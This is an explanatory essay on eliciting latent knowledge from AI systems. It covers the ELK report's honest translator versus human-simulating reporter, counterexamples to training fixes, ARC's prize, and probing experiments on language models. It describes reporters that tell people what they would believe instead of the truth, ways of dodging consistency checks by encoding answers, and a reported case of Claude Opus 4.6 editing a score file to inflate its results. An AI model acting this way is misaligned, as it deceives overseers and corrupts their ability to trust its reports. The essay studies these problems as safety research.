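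Loss(*R*) = the average of ℓ(*b*, *a*, *v*, *q*, *R*(*q*, *z*)) over the training examples.

The person never sees *z*, so she can only grade an answer by comparing it with what the footage and actions lead her to believe.

The owners want a direct translator, a reporter that answers according to what *z* represents as happening. But training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out from *z* what the footage shows and then answers as a person who had watched it would. Both get a perfect score:

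1. People ask only questions they can answer correctly, so every entry in the answer key is true.
2. The predictor understands these simple scenes, so the direct translator's answers are also true and match the key.
3. The key records what a person believes after seeing the footage, so the human simulator's answers match it too.
4. Both reporters therefore have a loss of zero, and nothing in the data favours either.

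They disagree only when the footage would fool a person. For the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", three cases are enough to show this:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Answer key | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes it | A diamond | Not in the training data | No | Yes |

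Adding the third case to the training data would make things worse if the person marking it could see only the footage. She would enter "yes", and the direct translator would lose points for answering correctly.

A direct translator and a human simulator can give different answers even when nobody is trying to deceive the user. Suppose a health minister asks an oracle whether a new programme will reduce malaria, and the oracle's predictor expects recorded cases to fall because clinics will run out of test kits. A direct translator would answer "no". A human simulator would answer "yes", because it would predict that the minister will see the figures and believe that malaria has declined. The simulator has learned something like the concept "whatever a gemmologist would call a diamond" instead of the concept "diamond".

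Mistakes in the answer key favour the human simulator. Suppose each mismatch with the key adds one to the loss, and the graders are wrong about one question in a thousand. A direct translator then has an average loss of 0.001, while a human simulator copies the graders' mistakes and has a loss of zero. Christiano and colleagues consider aiming for an error rate of one in a billion. They also suggest rechecking or discarding any example that has a surprisingly large influence on what the reporter learns.

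Training can penalize a true answer for not being worded as a person would word it. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that many strings of text can correctly answer a question. To pick the one a person would use, a system needs a fairly good understanding of how people think, which a human simulator also needs. The ELK report proposes comparing each answer with an alternative and penalizing it only if it is unambiguously worse. But most of the report assumes that the data contain no errors, because even then a reporter that says what it knows and one that simulates a human would score equally well.

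### When imitation is simpler than translation

With the scores tied, the result depends on which reporter the training process finds more easily. The direct translator might seem easier to find, since the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is and the reporter only has to look it up. Suppose the predictor records what is at each point in space, and people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator can then find the diamond's coordinates and check which of these places contains them.

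The look-up becomes harder as the predictor's concepts get further from people's. The report illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but the imaginary people in this world see only rough totals of live cells and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or drift diagonally. To say where an object is, a direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, while a human simulator needs only the people's rules about how such objects behave.

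One of the objects has only 5 cells, so its pattern is easy to store. But suppose there are five kinds of object, each stored at one bit per cell, and a complete model of the people's reasoning takes a million bits. Once the patterns have more than 200,000 cells each, translating takes a longer program than imitating. The rule "drifts diagonally" would still be about as short as before.

Christiano worked on this problem in two earlier posts. In the first, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), he imagines a world model of a trillion bits that already includes people. Translating it into ordinary language takes another 10,000 bits, but pointing to the part that predicts people's answers takes only 1,000. He proposes training both kinds of answer together and requiring them to agree on the training questions. This would rule out so many possible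 models of people that it might offset the translator's 10,000 bits, though at best it would only remove the human simulator's advantage. A follow-up that came out of work with him, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, found numerous problems and patched some of them. In the second post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano considers an AI whose concepts differ from people's. An honest answer then needs a map *c* from states of the AI's model to states of the human model, and *c* may be very complicated. If there is a real cat in one room and a hacked camera showing a cat in another, *c* distinguishes the two. An AI imitating human answers would say "there is a cat" in both cases, because a person would see the same picture. Christiano doubts that his earlier method can handle this, but he also calls his argument that *c* is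 too complicated "kind of shaky".

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

The ELK report tests possible remedies in a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker tries to describe a predictor for which that method could produce a reporter that gives clearly false answers even though the predictor "knows" better. One plausible case defeats the method, even if it is unlikely to arise in practice.

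Most of the remedies add a second term to the loss, so that training minimizes Loss(*R*) + λ × Penalty(*R*), where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Since both reporters have a loss of zero, training should select the one with the smaller penalty. The builder first tries penalizing complexity. A human simulator must contain a whole model of a person's reasoning, while a direct translator needs only the relevant concepts, and very few of those if it answers a single question about diamonds. The breaker responds by proposing a predictor so large and alien that even the concept of a diamond takes more space to define than a person's reasoning does, as in the Game of Life.

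Next, the builder penalizes computing time. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, a translator that has to read most of them will be slow too, but it still has an advantage because the predictor has already worked out what happened. A human simulator has to work that out again from the footage, using a person's concepts. Training questions that are hard to work out from the footage but easy to look up could therefore favour the honest translator. The breaker answers that the training data might not contain such questions, and that the hardest ones, such as what an encrypted message means, might be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones, because a cleverly chosen set of questions might still overcome it.

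In a related proposal, the builder penalizes the reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen that rips an hour later. A direct translator can report the theft once the predictor has computed that it happens. A human simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether the screen will rip, since that determines what a person will believe, so it incurs a larger penalty.

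The counterexample is a more careful robber, who hacks the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. When he hacks the camera, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether he will take the diamond, but it is already clear that people will think it is safe. A reporter that stops there and answers "yes" is faster than the direct translator.

The builder can also penalize reporters that would work with almost any predictor. A human simulator would be penalized because it needs only the predicted footage, whereas a direct translator would produce gibberish if the predictor stored its concepts differently. The breaker can respond with a human simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers if it isn't. This check adds little to the reporter's complexity when the predictor has a short description, such as a few laws of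 physics.

### Looking for answers that don't fit together

A trainer who can't tell whether a single answer is true may still find a problem by examining thousands of answers together. Suppose the vault repeatedly reads one part of its memory, and these repeated reads can corrupt the camera. The predictor models this effect and assigns tampering a probability of 49%. People notice the reads but think they are harmless, so they assign tampering a probability of 1%. The predictor and the people both assign a 1% probability to the vault actually stopping the thief.

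The predictor therefore predicts that the footage will show a safe diamond about half the time, while people would have expected this only 2% of the time. To a person who sees such footage, tampering and a real rescue seem equally likely explanations, and she has little reason to believe both. So across many runs, the human simulator gives each an average probability of about 25%. If the two events were independent, they would happen together about 6% of the time, but the simulator's answers imply a probability well below 1%. The direct translator gives tampering 49% and a rescue 1%, and its answers show no such pattern. A trainer could penalize answers in which one event almost rules out the other for no apparent reason.

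But a reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the pattern disappears. To do this, it needs information about where people's expectations are wrong. Consulting the full predictor every time may take too much computation, but a model slightly better than people's might be enough. If a person's model has *N* variables and the predictor's has 10¹² × *N*, a model with 2 × *N* variables could reveal many of the person's mistakes with very little computation.

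Christiano and colleagues suspect that a system can always find some way to cheat, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. Putnam's example of the cat and the cherry is an extreme case of how little consistency can settle. However, they call their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check may yet make honesty the easiest strategy.

### Giving people better answers to train on

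Another approach is to make the answers used in training more accurate. A person could operate the vault herself, try to fool other people who watch the footage, and then write down what she did. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and she exploits one. Someone watching might check three others and conclude that nobody has tampered with anything. A reporter that imitates the watcher would then get the answer wrong, while a direct translator would get it right.

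But the watcher could have understood the ninth flaw if she had thought of it. A reporter could therefore simulate a very thorough person who checks all hundred and get a perfect score on everything the operator can think of. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands, such as an unknown way to corrupt a memory chip.

AI assistants might help people learn that physics, but Christiano and colleagues want a solution that takes little more computation than training the original system. Otherwise, developers would be tempted to build the dishonest version because it needs less computation. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If so, people and their assistants would fall behind the predictor, and the reporter could learn to simulate the best-informed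 people possible within the computation limit.

The last proposal in this series is for people to adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, even if they couldn't have discovered it themselves. But that model might not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". People who used it could predict the footage perfectly and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there, so the problem of ontology identification would remain.

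### How much the counterexamples prove

These counterexamples are all thought experiments. They show that each method could fail with some possible predictor, but they are little evidence of how often it would fail with a real one. Christiano and colleagues accept that training on easy questions might be enough to produce an honest reporter. They focus on the worst case because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could break down with little warning soon after AI becomes more capable than people. They can also test ideas much faster on paper than by experiment.

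In a review posted under the Alignment Research Center's announcement, one reader who had worked on ELK objected that it seems more natural to rank methods by how much they reduce the risk. The report's practical advice is closer to this view. It recommends training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely learned to answer as a person would, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention even when the other reporters disagree. This works only if at least one reporter reports the tampering, which is easier to achieve than making every reporter honest.

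### Questions with an unambiguous answer

Christiano and colleagues require the reporter to answer only "narrow" questions, which already mean something to the person asking and which anyone who understood what had happened would answer the same way. "Is the diamond still in the room?" is a narrow question if a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off, but not if he replaces its atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years. In that case, the reporter may give either answer.

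The restriction allows some false theories. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and ten guests catch flu at a party. Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because the virus explains the pattern that people use the word for. If a poisoner made the guests ill instead, it should say there was no miasma. But they add that "miasma" is too vague for a wrong answer to count as a failure. Their answer treats "miasma" more generously than the firewood buyer's "phlogiston". A doctor who wanted to prevent the next outbreak would presumably prefer to hear about the virus.

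People questioning the system mainly want to know why things look normal. If a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, that is usually because nobody has touched it. If someone has swapped it for an identical one, the answer "It's the same chair, nothing happened to it" would be clearly wrong. That answer would also be wrong if someone had replaced the chair one small piece at a time, even though philosophers could argue about whether the result is the same chair. So the reporter doesn't need a theory of identity for chairs, as long as it can tell an ordinary history from a suspicious one.

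"Is the lake clean?" would probably be a narrow question only if the asker had made clear that she wanted to swim. ELK's narrow questions resemble those in SimpleQA, which includes only questions with one indisputable answer. But SimpleQA's question writers knew the answers, while the ELK report also considers clear questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Leaving the judgement to people

Christiano and colleagues want people to judge plans themselves after getting the facts from the reporter. Asking the reporter "How good are the consequences of this plan?" would be far outside the narrow version of ELK. A minister comparing malaria programmes could ask how many people would fall ill under each one, who would lose access to a clinic, and whether the recorded figures would be accurate, and then rank the programmes herself. Much less would then depend on the line in Karnofsky's program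 that builds a utility function from the user's request.

This is harder when a plan has consequences that nobody alive can evaluate. The report's tentative solution is a chain of delegation. A person looks only at what would happen to her over the next day under different plans, and chooses which future version of herself she would most trust to decide. She might, for example, choose a version that has eaten over one that has missed a meal. That version chooses a later one in the same way, and the chain continues, with the AI predicting each choice. The last person in the chain, who may have had many years to think, judges the original plans. At each step the reporter only has to supply ordinary facts, such as whether the person is alive and whether anyone has faked what her cameras show.

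The chain could go wrong without anyone noticing. In one of the report's examples, a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement that leads him, five years later, to devote his life to making paperclips. He can't find anything wrong with how he decided this, and the manipulation is too subtle for narrow ELK to reveal. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing him with versions of himself who saw other advertisements. If nearly all of them think the paperclips are a bad idea, he should distrust his own conclusion. They admit that making this method precise would take much more work. They also assume that an AI can keep people safe while they deliberate, and that people are willing to wait.

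The plan partly supports the argument that accuracy involves hidden value judgements. The interpretation map is learned from people's answers rather than derived from the words of a question, and people decide which questions are clear enough to include. The restriction to narrow questions depends on similar judgements. Christiano and colleagues count a reporter as failing only if it "hid something that matters", and what matters depends on people's interests. They care whether a person on camera is real or a moving picture, but not whether the reporter can describe unfamiliar chemistry in her neurons.

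However, the reporter can leave value judgments to the people who use its answers. It needs to know what people mean by "alive", "diamond" and "the same chair" in ordinary cases, but it doesn't need a formula for how good an outcome is, and it doesn't need to settle moral disagreements or know what people would want after long reflection. Whether this is enough depends partly on how often important questions are narrow, as "Is she still breathing?" usually is, and how often they are like "Is she free?", which often isn't.

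### The prize and ARC's later direction

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose solutions and said that ELK was unsolved in the worst case and that it could describe a failure for every training method it had thought of. ARC received 197 proposals in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Karnofsky, whose planner worked like Google Maps, was among the winners.

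To win, a proposal only had to survive the counterexamples that ARC had already listed, even if it didn't solve the problem. ARC then published new counterexamples to the main families of ideas. The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, in the hope that true answers would be the most useful. But a reporter could make its answers useful by turning them into a code. For example, it could use its answers about the far side of the moon, which nobody in the vault can check, to pass on information about something else.

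Another winner proposed penalizing sudden changes in a reporter's answers. For example, a thief might raise a fake screen in front of the camera, faster at each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so a direct translator describes them in almost the same way, while a human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to define a small change in terms of the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes that state very little, even though the new sentence describes a very different world.

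Three of the winning entries propose training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. The first predictor would be so simple that honesty was the reporter's easiest strategy, and each later reporter would need only a small update. Machine learning researchers commonly have a similar hope that a system that starts out honest will stay honest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that at some point switches to a completely new way of modelling the world. The direct translator would then need a whole new mapping from the predictor's model to human terms, and it might be easier for the reporter to start imitating people instead.

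ARC said that most submissions explored approaches it had also considered. Before the contest, Christiano had put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. After the contest, another reviewer of the report believed ELK was still an open problem.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most interested in asking why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers might fit this expectation because of a simple connection inside the predictor, such as a strong link between two neurons that represent the diamond at those times. A human simulator's answers would fit it because the simulator had searched for a story that people would believe. The researchers hoped to favour the first kind of reason, but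 they had no precise definition of a reason.

The Alignment Research Center later released a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, a problem it then described as central to its approach to ELK. Presuming independence means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to connect them. A precise version of that rule might also help with the reporter, by defining what counts as a reason for two of the reporter's answers to be related.

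## What experiments find inside trained models

The predictors in the ELK report are imaginary. Since late 2022, researchers have been looking for human concepts inside real networks, mostly language models.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. These correspond to the internal state *z* that ELK's reporter reads. The simplest reporter is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. A few thousand labelled examples are enough to train one, but in ELK people don't have labels for the questions that matter most.

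### Searching for truth without an answer key

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe with no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It works like this:

1. Write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with the answer "No" (*x*⁻).
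2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a probe *p*, which gives each text a probability of being true, to minimize the average over all questions of

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

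The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes probabilities near 0.5, since otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by assigning 0.5 to everything.

| Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

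The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same perfect score, so CCS can sort questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "yes". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling of the groups gave the higher accuracy, so they used the answer key for that one choice.

The tests covered six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment for any general bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Rewording the questions changed the accuracy of CCS about half as much as that of direct answers.

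In another test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to induce more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models. But the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A direct translator would behave in roughly this way, though the evidence comes from only one model.

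### Any yes-or-no feature passes the test

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy their consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies them. Let *h* be any such feature, for example 1 if a question contains the letter Q and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. Its loss on each question is

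[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0,

because *h* is either 0 or 1. This probe answers "yes" to every question with a Q in it, and CCS gives it a perfect score. A second theorem shows that for any probe at all, there is another with the same loss that follows whatever feature one likes. (This uses a slightly corrected version of the loss.)

The theorems don't show that training will find such probes, or even that a linear probe can express them. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, many of them on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They took film reviews that CCS could sort by whether the reviewer liked the film, and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

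In the second experiment, an opinion replaced the random word. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, again chosen at random, on whether the review was positive. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's answer for the text in question, and only showed that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer for companies and the right answer for everything else, although the probes differed only in their random starting points. Two simpler methods were less affected.

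A feature for Alice's beliefs would cause the same problem as a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to affect more elaborate consistency checks too, since a person's beliefs are mostly consistent and a language model needs to represent many people's beliefs to predict what they write. But they admit that the probe in the second experiment may only have detected whether the two verdicts in each text, Alice's and the one the researchers had appended, were the same word.

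The simplest explanation of these results is that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. One of the simpler methods, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, gives much the same answers without using the consistency conditions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to step 3. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge.

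The methods also did better on a set of questions about common misconceptions when the prompt said to "interpret each question literally" and to avoid popular myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these instructions shouldn't matter if the methods detect truth. That seems too strong, because an instruction to read a question literally can change its meaning. The answer to "Do cats have nine lives?" is "no" if the question is about biology and arguably "yes" if it is about the proverb. Some of the difference could come from the model interpreting the questions differently, in which case a probe that perfectly tracked truth would change its answers too.

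### Models trained to give wrong answers

Labels for easy questions help a great deal if a probe trained on them also works on hard questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models trained to give wrong answers on cue. The models answer correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make a systematic mistake if the name is "Bob". In the arithmetic task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 48 as the answer to 13 + 25. Mallen and colleagues built twelve sets of questions and trained eight models on each, making 96 "quirky" models.

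Researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. The two differ in Bob's prompts, so testing on those shows which one the probe learned.

Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random true statement than to a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's own wrong labels scored 0.53 on average, which served as the floor, and one trained and tested on Alice's answers scored 0.87, the ceiling. The best probe scored 0.79, so it recovered about

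(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 76%

of the gap. (Mallen and colleagues give 75%, presumably from unrounded scores.) With questions of the same difficulty in training and testing, the figure was 89%. So the correct answer is usually still there when the model outputs something else, and a simple probe can find it.

Probes on the middle layers tended to give the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes gave the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best one on familiar questions, which doesn't require labels for the untruthful cases. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, which is how its inventors meant it to be trained.

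They also built an alarm that compares the probes' outputs across all layers with the pattern for Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. This approach is close to ELK's practical advice to treat any report of tampering as a warning, except that the alarm doesn't identify what is wrong.

These conditions are favourable because the models had learned to answer correctly for Alice, and most of the training that produced Bob's errors changed the weights only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights, the best recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. Bob's mistakes also follow one simple rule per subject. A model that had learned to say whatever would convince a health minister might have no such clear separation between what it represents and what it outputs.

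Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play a game like Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. Methods that read the model's activations recovered the word, but so did methods that used only its ordinary output. An experiment like this is a useful check on the tools, but it gives little reason to prefer methods that read activations.

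### Asking one model about another's activations

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. A person using an oracle wants to ask anything, so researchers have begun training language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Alexander Pan and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name LatentQA. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends it from narrow tasks, such as describing a model's hidden instructions, to questions of any kind. The resulting models, called activation oracles, are closer to ELK's reporter than any other tool described here.

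The oracle's training has three parts: conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and exercises in which it receives a run of activations and predicts the text before or after them. The last part needs no human labels, so it can use almost any text. To check that the oracle's answers come from the activations, the researchers asked about things that the activations encode but the text doesn't state. Some of these tests used models whose further training the oracle had never encountered.

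That check matters because of a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. Activations carry a lot of information about the words that produced them. Suppose a model mistakes a sarcastic review for praise, and someone asks the activation oracle whether the model thinks the review is positive. The oracle could reconstruct the review, detect the sarcasm and wrongly answer "no", even though the model took the review as positive. The model's reading of most reviews matches their actual meaning, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the mistake. The paper's partial remedies are better training conversations, text the model wrote itself, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger activation signal.

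An activation oracle can also fail in the opposite way, by not reporting something the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and an activation oracle being able to put it into words. After further training, an activation oracle can fail to report particular concepts even when they are present. A "no" from it may therefore mean that the concept is absent or that the activation oracle can't read it. In that study, the activation oracle received one list of numbers per token, only from the eighteenth layer. It is hard to tell what share of a model's content such a system misses, because it reports only what someone thinks to ask about.

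### The words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took another approach. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they looked for the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to say that word, now or later. They did this without training a second model.

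If *h*_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token *t*, a small change to it will slightly change the final layer at that token and at every later token *t′*. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t.

They then multiply the activations by *J*_ℓ and apply the step that Claude itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token:

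lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ)).

Here *W*_U is the matrix that produces the scores, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context, so the list shows what the activations generally make Claude likely to say. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is the set of activation patterns that can be formed by adding a few of these word patterns.

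*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports, for example, that the list includes "ERROR" when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has mentioned, and a protein's function when Claude reads the protein's raw letters.

To test whether Claude's reports depend on these patterns, the researchers changed the patterns. They asked Claude to think of a sport, found "Soccer" at the top of the list, and replaced its pattern with the one for "Rugby". Claude then said it had been thinking of rugby. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. A single swap of "China" in place of "France" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. These tests are much stronger evidence than a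 correlation because they show that Claude uses the patterns when it answers.

The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude and holds only a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers deleted its most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

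In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Some part of the network still represented the language correctly, but Claude didn't use that representation to answer the direct question. The researchers caused this split, so the experiment doesn't show how often one arises naturally. The result could still matter for an oracle, because a report can accurately reflect the part of a model that produces reports and be wrong about what the rest of the model is using.

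The lens has other gaps. In its basic form it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output from roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. It also produces a list of words rather than statements, so somebody has to interpret the list, much as an oracle has to interpret a question. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file to make its results look better, and "realistic" appeared in the J-space as it decided to do so. Anthropic thinks this probably shows that the model meant the false figures to look plausible, but the word alone could also mean that the model judged the figures to be realistic. Words can even appear because Claude has been told to avoid them. When the researchers told it not to think about something, the concept was more active than if they had never mentioned it.

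Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and Anthropic has released code so that others can do the same. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, examine the work from a neuroscience perspective. They exchanged questions with one of the researchers for weeks while the paper was still changing, partly in response to them. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication.

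### Chess concepts that people lack

The J-lens can't find a concept that has no word. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, is a good place to look for such concepts because it became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of what AlphaZero had learned and teach it to grandmasters.

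AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along a line of play that it preferred, *z*⁺, with those along a line that it rejected, *z*⁻. They then looked for a direction *v*, using as few of the activations as possible, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

for the pairs they compared. Such a direction might represent an idea behind AlphaZero's choices, or it might be an accident. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version, likens the search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

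To filter the candidate concepts, the researchers first tested whether each one could be taught. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose the same moves as the stronger version in new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They next discarded concepts that AlphaZero's activations on human games could already account for, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates remained.

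Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. If these were divided equally among the three stages, the smallest gain was one extra puzzle out of 16 and the largest was five out of 12. With so few players and puzzles, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts rather than getting used to AlphaZero's style of puzzle.

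Even so, the experiment offers a way to convey a concept that matches nothing in human language. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without a name or definition. But the method selects for concepts that a learner can pick up from examples. Many of the rejected directions were probably noise, but some may have been concepts that AlphaZero uses but that can't be taught this way.

Human concepts can also become harder to detect inside a network that plays chess well. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-level chess transformer, the kind of network behind language models. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play. The deeper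 layers may have replaced these concepts with others, or may store them in a form that the researchers' methods couldn't read.

Language models learn by predicting what people write, so they have more use for human concepts than a chess network does. Finding the concept "spider" inside Claude is therefore not very surprising, and the results fit the hope behind natural latents that different minds often share concepts. There is fairly good evidence that present language models contain many everyday concepts and that people can read some of them out, even when the model's output is wrong. But researchers checked nearly all of these readings against answers that people already had, so we can only guess how well the same tools work on questions that nobody can answer.

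A system that learned mainly from sensor readings, laboratory experiments or games against itself might have no vocabulary for a J-lens to use. People could still train probes on the questions they can answer, with the risks that the ELK report describes. Language models may share some of this problem, because developers also train them by rewarding successful results, which may make their concepts less like human ones. A malaria forecaster that had learned only from satellite images and clinic records might track something that predicts outbreaks better than anything epidemiologists have thought of. The health minister could perhaps learn to recognize it from examples, as the grandmasters did, but she couldn't ask about it before then.

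## Choosing which truth to tell

Suppose a patient asks an oracle about a new treatment. Even if the oracle understands the question and its reporter reads the facts correctly from its world model, it still has to decide what to tell her. Its full forecast might cover hundreds of possible effects over twenty years, but she wants a sentence or two. Any answer that short leaves something out, and what it leaves out affects what she will believe.

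Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe this choice as a trade-off between truth and simplicity. Hardly any short answer is exactly right, so an oracle that strongly favoured truth would reply "undetermined" to nearly everything. If it could answer at any length, it might list atoms instead. An oracle that strongly favoured simplicity would reply "yes" or "no" even when neither was adequate. A useful oracle has to fall between these extremes, so its builders must permit some distortion. Armstrong and his colleagues add that nobody has defined the permitted distortion in terms that a non-human could use.

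### Three true answers for one patient

Let *P* be the oracle's probabilities for the possible outcomes, and let *B*ₘ be the probabilities that the listener will have after she hears the answer *m*. A distortion measure *d* gives the gap between the two a number. The oracle could then choose the answer that minimizes

*d*(*P*, *B*ₘ) + λ × length(*m*),

where λ is the penalty for each extra word. If λ is close to zero, answers become endless, and if it is very high, the oracle says "yes" and stops. But even when everyone agrees on the length, somebody still has to choose *d*.

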